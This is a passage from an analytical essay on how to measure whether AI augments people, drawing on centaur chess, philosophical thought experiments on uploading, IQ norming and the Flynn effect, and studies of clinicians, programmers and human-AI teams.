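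Garry Kasparov, the world champion who lost to Deep Blue in 1997, tried the idea a year later in León, Spain. He and Veselin Topalov each had a computer with a chess program and a database of a few million games. Kasparov (2010) recalls in *The Chess Master and the Computer* that he had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier, but this match ended 3–3. He concluded that the computers had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics.

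That explanation is plausible, although ten games are not much evidence. The match shows that a tool can make two people more equal, but no computer played alone, so the results can't show whether either person improved on the computer.

A 2005 "freestyle" tournament on Playchess.com came closer to a proper test. Anyone could enter, with any combination of people and machines. According to Kasparov, a strong player with a fairly weak laptop outclassed Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess. Since the laptop was weaker than Hydra, the person must have contributed a good deal.

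Two American amateurs won the tournament using three computers at once. They had less chess knowledge than the grandmasters they beat and less computing power than some other entrants, but they were better at directing their machines to examine a position deeply. Kasparov attributed their victory to a better process. To measure exactly how much the amateurs added, one would have to run the same three computers without them, perhaps choosing moves by majority vote. Still, the tournament is good evidence that people could improve on the play of the engines of the time.

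Shoresh (2024), in *Modeling the Centaur*, notes that human-machine teams, which players call centaurs, outperformed both the best people and the best machines in freestyle chess events from 2005 to 2008. Some centaur players said they could identify positions in which they had an advantage over their program, even though it was much stronger overall.

A player who works with an engine needs to judge when to overrule it. Suppose the player follows the engine except when they think they have found a better move. If a good correction helps as much as a bad one hurts, overruling the engine helps only when the player is right more than half the time. As the engine improves, this happens in fewer positions. Eventually the best policy is never to overrule it, and the human contributes nothing.

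Shoresh used two chess programs to study whether a weaker player can still help a superhuman engine. Maia imitates human players, and Leela learned entirely by playing against itself. A third network learned to recognise which of the two was better suited to a position. The results suggest that such teams could in principle improve a lot on their members. No person took part, so a team may be able to benefit from human-style chess without a human, if one program can imitate human judgement well enough to supply ideas the engine lacks and another can decide when to use them.

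Correspondence chess, in which players have days to consider each move, offers better evidence about real people. Before engines were strong, good players won by wide margins. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* reports that Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship with 12 more wins than losses. Its author, a long-standing competitor, won a North American event with nine more wins than losses as late as 1996, when publicly available engines were still too weak to matter much.

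Correspondence chess's international federation allows engines, and all the top players now use them, according to *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion*, a discussion on the US Chess forum. In that championship, nobody won more than two games, and only the player who finished last lost more than two. One forum member checked a couple of that player's losses with an engine and found that the final positions were even, so the player probably lost those games for some reason other than bad moves.

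The next final ran from November 2022 to August 2025 and ended with 126 draws and ten wins. *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) explains that all ten wins resulted from the sudden death of one competitor, the former champion A. S. Dronov. Ten players shared the title. The organisers could not find the usual 17 qualified players willing to enter the following final, and started it with 15.

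If 2.4% of such games normally had a winner, 126 consecutive draws would occur less than 5% of the time, assuming the games were independent. The true rate of wins is therefore probably very low. People differ greatly in chess ability, so if they still contributed much to their teams, the better players would probably win occasionally.

The draws don't prove that the humans contributed nothing. All the finalists were experts and might have contributed equally. Perfect play may also lead to a draw, in which case even improving on the engine's moves would not change the result. A direct test would enter the same engines, with the same hardware and thinking time, but without their human partners. If these engines also drew every game, the finalists would be adding nothing to the score, even if they improved the analysis. On present evidence, that seems the most likely outcome in slow, top-level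 chess.

Researchers have not concentrated on this question. In *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) mapped 84 sets of studies published since 2023 and found human-AI collaboration less explored than topics such as evaluating positions and choosing moves. They also warned against confusing better human performance with synergy, which requires the pair to outperform both the person alone and the machine alone. For example, an average player who copies an engine's moves plays far better than before, but no better than the engine.

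Chess computers have also made people better at playing without them. Bobby Fischer became a grandmaster at 15 in 1958, a record that stood until 1991. By 2010, Kasparov counted twenty more times that someone had broken it, and Sergey Karjakin had earned the title at 12. Young players everywhere could practise against a top-level opponent at home and study millions of games. Karjakin's moves in a tournament were still his own. This augmentation is modest, and leaves players well below the best engines, but they keep the improvement when they play without a computer.

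The contribution test's result therefore changes over time. A grandmaster with an engine was an augmented player in 2005 but may now add nothing to the engine's play, despite being no worse at chess. The result also applies to only one task, since a person who can't improve an engine's moves might still improve a scientific program's choice of experiments.

### Setting the goals

A person might stop contributing to a machine's performance and still decide what it does. Brin's idea of the computer as an extra layer of brain, with the person supplying the desires, depends on this being possible.

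An advantage of the goals test is that a stronger machine does not automatically fail it, but the test is too easy to pass. A taxi passenger chooses the destination without becoming a better driver. A superintelligence that obeyed a six-year-old would also pass, even though the child would not have become superintelligent.

The test also depends on what counts as setting a goal. Chalmers discusses how designers might give a machine human values, either by programming them directly or by rewarding certain actions. If that counted as setting goals, every well-designed AI would be an augmented version of its designers, even after they died. It seems more reasonable to require that a living person can still change the goals and have the system follow the new ones.

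In 1993, Vinge recommended a more demanding role for users, in which they would guide the program as much as it informed them. He thought decision-support software was too much like an oracle. Users who guide a program in this way influence how the work is done as well as its purpose. Choosing only the goal shows who is in charge, which matters for the distribution of power, but it is little evidence of whose intelligence is doing the work.

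### Four hard cases

| Case | Does the person contribute? | Does the person set the goals? | Does the person persist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| User of a present-day brain implant | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Researcher directing many AI agents | Depends on the task and the agents | Yes, at least the main ones | Yes |
| Gradual replacement of every neuron | No separate machine for comparison | Yes, if the person persists | Probably |
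| Uploaded brain, original destroyed | No separate machine for comparison | Yes, if the person persists | Philosophers disagree |

The implant user passes all three tests, because the decoder has nothing to decode without the patient's brain. Today's patients are augmented but not superhuman. Kurzweil's merger would be harder to classify. If artificial neurons in distant computers did nearly all of someone's thinking, researchers could in principle run them without the brain and check whether the results got worse. If they did not, the brain would be adding little or nothing, much as a modern grandmaster adds little or nothing to a chess engine.

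A researcher who directs AI agents remains the same person and chooses the problem. The researcher's contribution is harder to measure because the agents need some instruction before they can start. A fair comparison might give the agents a one-sentence description of each problem and no further help. Suppose they solve 60 of 100 problems this way, and 75 when the researcher reviews their plans. The researcher's contribution is 15 more solved problems. If the next version of the agents solves 90 with or without the review, that contribution falls to zero, even though the researcher does the same work as before.

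This score leaves out the choice of which 100 problems to attempt. A researcher with unusually good judgement about what matters might add a great deal by choosing well. But if the agents became better at choosing problems too, the researcher would only be approving their work. The researcher would still have a position of authority, perhaps an important one, but calling them superhumanly intelligent would be misleading.

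Gradual replacement raises the question of persistence. In Chalmers's method, a tiny device attaches itself to a neuron, learns to imitate its behaviour and then takes its place. The device repeats this with other neurons until it has replaced them all, while overall behaviour stays the same.

A person can't survive in any worthwhile sense without consciousness, so Chalmers considers what might happen to it as the brain's components are gradually replaced. If consciousness vanished suddenly, replacing one tiny component would have to end it. If it faded, people would have badly degraded experience while insisting that nothing had changed. He finds both implausible and concludes that consciousness would remain. Philosophers who think only living tissue can be conscious would reject this conclusion.

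To consider whether identity survives gradual replacement, Chalmers imagines a man, Dave, who has 1% of his brain replaced with artificial parts every month. No single replacement seems to turn him into someone else. But if Dave is the same person after each step, he is the same person after 100 months, when his brain is entirely artificial. One objection is that many small changes may add up to a large one, as when a heap disappears grain by grain, and that Dave might survive only to a degree. Chalmers answers that the matter in our brains also gets replaced over the years, and we don't usually think this is slowly killing us.

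Dave probably passes the persistence test, but the contribution test doesn't apply to him, because there are never two partners who could work separately. He isn't superhuman, because his new neurons only do what the old ones did. By Chalmers's stipulation, he still becomes an AI after the first month if he is at least as intelligent as an average person. Here the persistence test seems better than the material in his head for judging whether he is still an augmented human.

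Uploading the whole brain at once is more controversial. Suppose a computer scans Dave and runs a conscious copy, DigiDave, while the original remains alive. Most people would say that the biological man is Dave and would keep his house and friends. If DigiDave is not Dave while the original lives, it is hard to see why destroying the original should turn the copy into Dave. But if Dave survives gradual replacement, one could speed up the process from months to minutes and then seconds, with no obvious point at which it would start to kill him.

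These arguments support opposite conclusions, and Chalmers leans towards survival without being certain. He cites a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers about a similar case, a teletransporter that destroys a person and builds a copy from new matter. In the survey, 38% accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and 31% the view that the person dies. Chalmers would undergo gradual uploading himself but would hesitate to undergo destructive uploading.

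Copying makes the classification even harder. If a thousand copies of Dave worked together on a problem, they might achieve far more than any living person, but they could not all be the same person as the man the computer scanned. Vinge expected superhuman minds to copy and merge parts of themselves, and speculated that the bandwidth of the connection between minds might distinguish self from others. On that view, whether the copies of Dave were one superhuman person or a thousand ordinary people might depend on how fast the link between them was.

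## Choosing the unaugmented baseline

Calling a person, a pair or a thousand copies of Dave superhuman means comparing them with humans who have no such help. The unaugmented baseline is what those humans can do. It isn't a single quantity, because anyone measuring it has to choose a person, a list of aids to take away and a date.

Suppose someone with an AI assistant solves 70 of the 100 problems in an exam. Without the assistant, the average person solves 30, an expert 65 and the best person alive 90. If the person taking the exam is average, the assistant has more than doubled their score, which is a very large augmentation. They are still not superhuman, because another human can do better unaided. Studies of a tool usually compare its users with the same people or similar people working without it, so they can show that the tool helps without showing that its users exceed the best human.

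Deciding which aids to remove is harder. Someone who loses an AI assistant still has the internet, and someone who loses the internet still has books, a calculator and a pencil. In *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect*, a 1963 version of his report, Engelbart compared the augmented person with "an unaided human", but his own account of thinking makes it difficult to say who that is. He described four stages, in which people first form concepts without words, then attach symbols to them, then write the symbols down, and finally let a machine rearrange them. His example of the second stage was a shepherd with 27 sheep. A shepherd who can count needs to remember only that number to notice that a sheep is missing, while one who can't must remember what each sheep looks like. Hardly anyone would call a shepherd augmented for being able to count, even though people invented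 numbers just as they invented computers.

The baseline's date matters because the aids people take for granted keep changing. If the baseline is always what people can do today with their usual tools, it rises whenever the tools improve, and a human-machine pair could get much better every year without pulling further ahead of it. Genewein and colleagues avoid this by giving the experts in their definition of ASI the technology of 2010. Chalmers similarly fixes the human level by current standards.

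### Why IQ cannot show a gain that everyone shares

Intelligence tests might seem to provide a ready-made baseline, but testers reset the average to 100 from time to time, which hides any gain that everyone shares. They convert a raw score x, such as the number of correct answers, into an IQ by comparing it with the average m and standard deviation s of a representative sample:

IQ = 100 + 15 × (x − m)/s.

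To renorm an IQ test, its publisher tests a new sample and recalculates the mean raw score, m, and the standard deviation, s. If a treatment has raised everyone's raw score, x, by the equivalent of 15 IQ points, m has risen by the same amount, so x − m is unchanged and the renormed scores don't show the gain. Doubling every raw score wouldn't change the IQ scores either, because x − m and s would both double.

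A treatment that reached only some people would change renormed scores, but in a misleading way. If half the population gained 15 points, the average would rise by 7.5 and the standard deviation would grow from 15 to about 16.8. After renorming, the treated half would average about 107 and the untreated half about 93. The treated people would appear to have gained only 7 points, and the others would appear to have lost 7 even though their abilities hadn't changed.

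### The Flynn effect

The political scientist James Flynn showed in the 1980s that a shared gain of this kind had already happened. People who took both the old and new versions of an IQ test tended to score higher on the old one, because its norms came from an earlier population that had done less well. Flynn used these comparisons to calculate that Americans had gained almost 14 points between 1932 and 1978, about three points a decade, while the official average stayed at 100. Psychologists have found similar rises in many other countries and call them the Flynn effect. On a Dutch military test of abstract patterns, young men gained about 20 points in the 30 years to 1982.

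These gains are too large to reflect a matching rise in intelligence. At three points a decade, an average American of 1950 would score 85 on the norms of 2000, lower than 84% of the later population. If scores had risen equally fast from 1900 to 1950, the average person of 1900 would score 70 on the same norms, the traditional threshold for intellectual disability. Half the adults of 1900 were obviously not intellectually disabled. Flynn concluded that the tests must measure something narrower than intelligence.

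The pattern of the gains supports him. Between 1947 and 2002, American children gained about 24 points on questions that ask what two things have in common, but fewer than five on vocabulary, arithmetic and general knowledge. Flynn's explanation was that modern life trains people to put things into abstract categories. Someone asked in 1900 what dogs and rabbits have in common might have said that you use dogs to hunt rabbits, but the answer that earns full marks is that both are mammals. If the general factor *g* had risen, the gains should also have been largest on the tests that depend on it most, and researchers have mostly not found this.

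Part of the rise in IQ scores may still reflect a real improvement. Better nutrition and health care probably helped children's brains develop, and abstract classification is a useful skill for learning science. But the Flynn effect is weak evidence that the average person has become much more intelligent in general.

This is a problem for anyone who wants to measure augmentation against old norms. A test with fixed norms would show every rise in scores, but not whether people had become more capable or only more familiar with a type of question. The same doubt would apply to a drug or an implant that raised scores on only a few tests. Scores have also started to fall in some countries, including Norway, so one cannot assume that the baseline always rises.

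### A pencil tied to a brick

Engelbart found it simpler to study a tool by taking it away than by the usual method of adding it and looking for an improvement. In his 1962 report, he imagined creatures with brains as powerful as ours whose neatest writing instrument was as awkward for them as a brick would be for us. He tied a pencil to a brick and timed how long it took to write "Augmentation is fundamentally a matter of organization".

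| Method | Seconds | Time relative to ordinary handwriting |
|---|---|---|
| Typewriter | 7 | 0.35 |
| Ordinary handwriting | 20 | 1 |
| Brick, large letters | 42 | 2.1 |
| Brick, smaller letters | 65 | 3.25 |

The typewriter saves 13 seconds if the baseline is an ordinary pencil and 58 if it is a pencil tied to a brick. We usually choose the ordinary pencil without thinking of it as an aid. *Writing Bricks* (Roach, 2024) quotes a later talk in which Engelbart said it was "only a matter of happenstance" that our bodies and tools let us write as fast as we do.

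Engelbart was more interested in how a society of brick-writers would differ from ours. Governments and merchants would keep different records, and people would be less inclined to do long calculations or write down careful arguments. They would learn more slowly and try fewer new ideas. This is plausible, but the experiment measured only writing speed. At the speeds it found, copying out an 80,000-word book would take about 64 hours with a pencil and 206 with a brick, ignoring fatigue. The extra 140 hours or so would not ruin a two-year project. The brick would do more harm to someone who thinks by writing, such as a mathematician who fills pages with attempts before one works.

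The experiment also differs from the situation Engelbart imagined because whoever held the brick had learned to write with light pencils. People who had grown up with bricks would have stronger arms, and Engelbart expected them to invent symbols that needed less movement. The 65 seconds therefore measure the effect of suddenly losing a familiar tool, and probably exaggerate the disadvantage of never having had it.

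### Before AI and after it

People who lose a tool may also perform worse than they did before they got it, if they stopped practising the skill while they had it. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect among doctors who use a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. A common measure of these doctors' skill is the adenoma detection rate, the proportion of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

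Four Polish centres introduced AI software for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. It marked possible growths on the screen, but the centres used it only on certain dates, so the same doctors worked with and without it. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the software arrived, to give doctors time to get used to it. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

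Before they had AI, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without it, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more patients.

So there are two baselines without AI, six points apart. If the doctors' detection rate with AI fell between them, the software would seem to make doctors worse than they were before it arrived, but better than they were without it once they had got used to it. The earlier baseline is the right one for deciding whether to buy the software, and the later one for predicting what will happen if it breaks down in a hospital that already has it.

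The choice of baseline could affect better-designed trials too. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 percentage points on average. Randomisation makes the patients in the two groups comparable. But if the same doctors treat both groups, and using AI makes them less careful without it, some of the measured benefit comes from lower detection in the comparison group.

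Whether AI caused the drop in Poland is uncertain. The study did not randomly assign doctors to AI exposure, and the two groups of patients differed somewhat. The later patients were younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. When Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, the odds of detection were still 31% lower after exposure, about the same as the unadjusted drop. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that seasonal variation, other changes in the mix of patients or trends over time could also explain the result, since the study covered short periods in a single country. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), the AI researcher Venet Osmani also gave reasons to be cautious about blaming AI alone. It would be surprising if doctors with an average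 of almost 28 years' experience had lost much of their skill in three months, though they might well have become less attentive on days when the software was off.

The consequences for patients may also be smaller than expected from the headline figure, because the number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed, at 0.062 per examination before and 0.063 after.

### A trial that took the AI away again

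*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison of this kind that was planned in advance. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped using it. The study used a slightly different measure, the proportion of examinations in which a doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

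| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

For the inexperienced doctors, AI seems to add 7.6 points compared with the period before it but only 3.2 compared with the period after. The three doctors with the highest rates at the start performed 41% of the examinations in the first phase and 71% in the last, which raised the overall rate. The higher rate afterwards is therefore weak evidence that the doctors learned from the software and kept over half of the benefit. When Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for which doctor performed each examination, they found practically no change between the first phase and the last, and concluded that the doctors had neither gained nor lost skill. They did not adjust for the patients, who were older in the last phase and less often had inflammatory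 bowel disease. Doctors find more polyps of this size in older patients and in those without the disease, so a small loss of skill could have gone unnoticed.

Even this careful design lacks one useful baseline, a group of trainees who practised without AI over the same period. The inexperienced doctors performed their last-phase examinations an average of about 17 months after their first-phase ones, and trainees normally improve over that time. If trainees without AI would have improved a good deal, a result of no change would suggest that AI held the doctors back.

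For experienced doctors, the Norwegian trial is fairly good evidence against a loss as large as the Polish one. Their odds of detection were 7% lower in the last phase than in the first, with a confidence interval from 24% lower to 12% higher, so a smaller loss is still possible. Alternating between days with and without AI, as the Polish doctors did, may also affect attention more than giving up AI altogether. The two studies do not establish that AI damages the skills of experienced doctors, but they show that researchers should measure performance without AI both before and after people use it.

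### Skills that people never acquire

Beginners who use AI might fail to acquire a skill. In a trial that Anthropic published in 2026, 52 programmers, most of them junior, had to learn a programming library that was new to them. A randomly chosen group could use an AI assistant. That group averaged 50% on a quiz taken without AI shortly afterwards, compared with 67% for the others, and had not worked significantly faster. Within the group, those who asked the assistant to explain things did better than those who simply had it write the code.

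Larger but less controlled evidence also suggests that how people use AI matters. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise for contests, from 2018 to 2025. Two users can produce the same work with AI even if one used it instead of practising and the other used it in addition to practising. Among ordinary users, stronger signs of AI use were associated with slower improvement in skill. Among newer users who had reached the ICPC, a major student contest that does not allow AI, a greater shift towards AI use was associated with better performance without it. The study suggests that the contest selects people who use AI to practise more effectively. If so, the results for these users are weak evidence of how AI affects most learners.

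In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles in three phases, with AI available only in the second. In the third phase, those who had asked AI for help solved 3.42 items correctly per minute, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't. The difference is about 11%, but people chose whether to ask, and those who found the puzzles difficult may have been more likely to do so. A more reliable finding is that people consistently performed better with AI than they did afterwards, so their performance with it was a poor guide to what they could later do without it.

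*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that controlled experiments have repeatedly found that AI can improve immediate performance while leaving later unaided ability unchanged or lower. The outcome depends a good deal on how people interact with the AI. The paper's concern is that AI companies' records show people using skills they already have, but not whether they are forming new ones. It doesn't argue that AI is already eroding learning on a large scale.

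If unaided skills did decline, the gap between people with AI and people without it would widen even if the AI never improved. Someone who defined the singularity by that gap might then conclude that the singularity was getting closer, when unaided people had only got worse. A baseline with a fixed date avoids both this mistake and the opposite one, which renorming causes.

### Developers with and without AI

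In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at the evaluation organisation METR studied 16 programmers working on large open-source projects they had contributed to for five years on average. Each listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and estimated how long they would take. A simulated coin toss then determined whether they could use AI for each one. Because the programmers listed the tasks before the toss, they couldn't save the easy ones for one condition.

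In the "without AI" condition, programmers could not use chatbots or AI-based code completion, but they could still use search engines, some of which rely on AI. The trial therefore measured what the newest tools added to a programmer's other usual tools.

Across 246 tasks, the programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected it to reduce their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them 20%. Economists had predicted a saving of 39%, and machine-learning experts 38%. The estimate is imprecise because there were so few programmers, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer.

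The programmers misjudged how AI affected their speed because they had to imagine the baseline, the time each task would have taken without AI. On average, a task that takes an hour without AI would take 71 minutes with it. To believe that AI saved 20%, someone who has just spent those 71 minutes must think the task would otherwise have taken 89 minutes. They don't also do the same task without AI, so they have no measured time to correct that estimate.

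The slowdown also depends on whom the trial studied. These programmers knew their code extremely well, and AI slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to the code it wrote. In an earlier trial that Becker and colleagues cite, developers built a basic web server 56% faster with AI, but this was a small task that required no knowledge of an existing project. AI might also have helped a newcomer to one of the projects in METR's trial, even though it slowed down the experts.

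### When nobody wants to be the baseline

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. In February, METR (2026) reported that AI seemed to reduce task time by 18% for the returning programmers and by 4% for the new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI.

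Some programmers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Others took part but withheld certain tasks. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had done this, and one admitted to avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. One programmer didn't finish any of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. Better AI probably wasn't the only reason for this reluctance, since METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50.

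Withheld tasks can hide a benefit. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the other six, so it reduces the total from 20 hours to 16, a saving of 20%. If the programmer submits only those six, the trial will find no saving. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably lower bounds. The bias may be less severe than in this example, since only a minority of tasks and programmers seem to be missing, but they are the ones AI is likely to help most.

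Surveys avoid the problem of recruitment because people need only imagine working without AI, but this means the baseline is again imagined. Between February and April, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI helped them. The median answer was that AI made them three times as fast, but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR phrased the question. METR's own staff, who knew how wrong the earlier programmers had been, reported the smallest gains in value. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures. METR could look at the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had exaggerated.

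The difference between speed and value comes partly from people choosing different tasks once they have AI. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build an interactive display of some data in one hour, when it would have taken 20 by hand. The researcher is 20 times as fast on that task. But without AI, the researcher wouldn't have spent 20 hours on something so minor, so AI added only one mildly useful display. An unaugmented baseline should therefore have people work without AI and let them choose the tasks they would do without it.

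Another way to avoid relying on people's imagination is to have AI estimate the baseline. The research group Epoch AI asked language models to judge how long an experienced engineer would need, without AI, for each contribution that 41 of the main contributors made to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. In the second quarter of 2026, these engineers produced more than 24 hours' worth of unaided work on 8% of their working days, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because engineers without AI would build less or build differently. The increase is still good evidence that some engineers now produce well beyond what one person could without AI, though longer code is not always more valuable.

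METR is considering several better experiments. It could pay people more for short, intensive trials. It could also give everyone the same tasks, so that nobody could hold back the ones AI is best at, but those tasks may not resemble the work people would choose. Or it could assign each programmer to use AI for everything or for nothing. This would reduce the incentive to withhold individual tasks, but make it even harder to recruit the people who depend on AI most.

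All these experiments measure people who have probably used AI before. A programmer who has used it for years and agrees to stop for a week is more like the person holding Engelbart's brick than like a programmer of 2020. As fewer people learn to program without AI, researchers who want to know what programmers could do before it existed will have to rely more on old records, as Flynn relied on old tests.

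## Measuring how much a tool adds to a person

Even a good baseline of how well people do without a tool doesn't measure how well the tool performs by itself. Someone who scores 60% alone and 90% with an AI assistant has clearly gained from it. But if the assistant would score 95% on its own, the person has lowered its score.

### Three scores

Let H be the score of a person working alone, M the score of the machine alone and P the score of the human-machine pair. One can then calculate three differences:

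- **Augmentation gain:** P − H
- **Human contribution:** P − M
- **Synergy:** P − max(H, M), where max(H, M) is the higher of the two separate scores

The gain measures whether the machine is worth using for a person who could work alone, and the human contribution measures whether a person is worth adding for someone who already has the machine. Synergy equals the smaller of the two, so it is positive only when the pair performs better than either the person or the machine alone.

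In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) asked people recruited online to spot fake hotel reviews or to identify birds in photographs, with or without advice from an AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, compare the results of the two tasks:

| Task | Person alone | Machine alone | Pair | Gain | Human contribution | Synergy |
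|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 | −4 | −4 |
| Birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 | +17 | +9 |

The machine improved people's results more on reviews than on birds. But the machine alone sorted the reviews more accurately than people working with it, whereas for birds the pair did better than either alone.

The AI in this experiment was a mock-up. Cabrera and colleagues fixed its answers so that it was right on 22 of 30 items, but told participants it was 90% accurate. In the review task, it was right on 19 of 20 ordinary reviews but only three of ten difficult ones, which were either very short or had more than three exclamation marks. The people who scored 69% saw a warning on each of these ten that the AI was only 40% or 20% accurate for reviews of that type.

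They could have used the warnings much better. A review is either genuine or fake, so if advice is right 20% of the time, the opposite is right 80% of the time. Even with no skill at judging reviews, someone who followed the AI on the ordinary reviews and contradicted it on the other ten would have scored 26 out of 30, or 87%, which is a synergy of 13 points.

The participants may have been learning to do something like this. A straight line fitted to their results rises by about 0.6 percentage points per review and reaches about 78% at the last one, above the machine's 73%. The analysis was exploratory and each group had only about 25 people, so both the trend and the four-point shortfall are uncertain. Still, people who are new to a machine may do worse with it than they would after practice.

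### The average of many experiments

Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments from papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed the 370 resulting effect sizes in standard deviations, using Hedges' *g*, a version of *d* with a small correction for experiments with few participants.

People working with AI did better on average than people working alone, with a gain of 0.64. But they did worse on average than the better partner, human or AI, would have done alone, with a synergy of −0.23 (confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

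The result depended strongly on which partner was better. Average synergy was 0.46 when people were better than the machine and −0.54 when the machine was better. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the machine's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the machine. This fits the bird and review results, and would also explain why chess players stopped improving on their engines as the engines got stronger.

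Synergy also varied with the type of task, averaging −0.27 when people chose from a fixed set of options and 0.19 when they created something, such as a text or an image. The positive average comes from only 34 effect sizes and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two averages is statistically significant.

The method may make synergy look slightly worse than it is, because experiments measure H and M with some error and the higher score is more likely to be an overestimate. This matters most when the partners are about equally good, so it probably can't explain all of the loss in experiments where the machine was well ahead.

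Most of the AI in these experiments was not generative, and the collection ends only months after chatbots became popular. The follow-up, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), describes a system of AI agents that finds and reads new papers on generative AI and updates the averages. By late October the system had extracted 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review.

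| Review | Average gain | Average synergy | Effect sizes for synergy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, mostly older AI | 0.64 | −0.23 | 370 |
| 2026, generative AI only | 0.53 | −0.35 | 171 |

Generative AI has not changed the overall pattern. The drop in synergy from −0.23 to −0.35 fits with machines now being further ahead of people, but the confidence intervals overlap a good deal, so the drop may not be real. The gain of 0.53 may be too high, because small experiments reported larger gains than big ones, which often happens when researchers don't publish disappointing results. The agents could also have misread some papers. Vaccaro and colleagues themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage, though a second AI found no errors in the numbers from another 30.

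Only 9% of the effect sizes in the newer review come with a score for the machine alone, so for the rest, readers can't tell whether the person contributed anything. The review also includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so most of the systems it covers are probably well behind current ones.

Better ways of working together might still produce synergy. In the 2026 review, pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. Only three experiments in the 2024 review had assigned the parts in advance. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a re-analysis of the 2024 data, found more promising results when people received explanations from the AI and were also told whether their answers were right. These comparisons are between different experiments, so something else about the experiments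 could have caused the differences.

### What the machine needs from the person

A machine's score when tested alone depends on what it is given. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked them which conditions might be responsible and what to do. Some had to consult one of three language models, while the others could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly web search or their own knowledge.

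When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, so the human contribution was below −60 percentage points. The gain was also negative, because people without the models had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition as people with them.

The answers got worse in two stages. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because people left out symptoms. The first message was incomplete in 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues examined closely. People then had to choose among the model's suggestions, only about a third of which were correct, and they did little better than chance.

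The comparison is somewhat unfair to the people, because the models working alone received a clear description that doctors had written. At home, the patient has to notice the symptoms and decide which ones to mention, and without the patient's description the model would have nothing to diagnose. The human contribution could therefore be very negative or very positive, depending on how much of the work someone has done before the model starts.

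People with some training can do much better. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students diagnosed several cases, and those with a language model were right 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the rest. One patient had granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare disease that inflames the blood vessels, which 85.3% of the students with the model and none of the others diagnosed correctly. The overall gain of 45 points is very large, but for this patient the knowledge presumably came mostly from the model.

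### Fulbright's share of the thinking

Instead of comparing scores, one could try to measure how much of the thinking each partner does. The computer scientist Ron Fulbright (2022), in *Calculating Cognitive Augmentation*, divides the machine's cognitive work by the person's:

A⁺ = W(machine) / W(person)

This augmentation factor is 0 for a person without a machine and 1 when the person and machine share the work equally. *Synthetic Expertise* (Fulbright and Walters, 2022) also describes six levels of augmentation, based on what the machine can do.

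| Level | What the machine does |
|---|---|
| 0. No augmentation | Nothing |
| 1. Assistive tools | Calculates and processes information, like an abacus or ordinary software |
| 2. Low-level cognition | Recognises patterns and speech, while the person makes all the high-level decisions |
| 3. High-level cognition | Understands concepts, criticises and converses |
| 4. Creative autonomy | Creates new things without supervision, though people may inspire them |
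| 5. Artificial intelligence | All the thinking |

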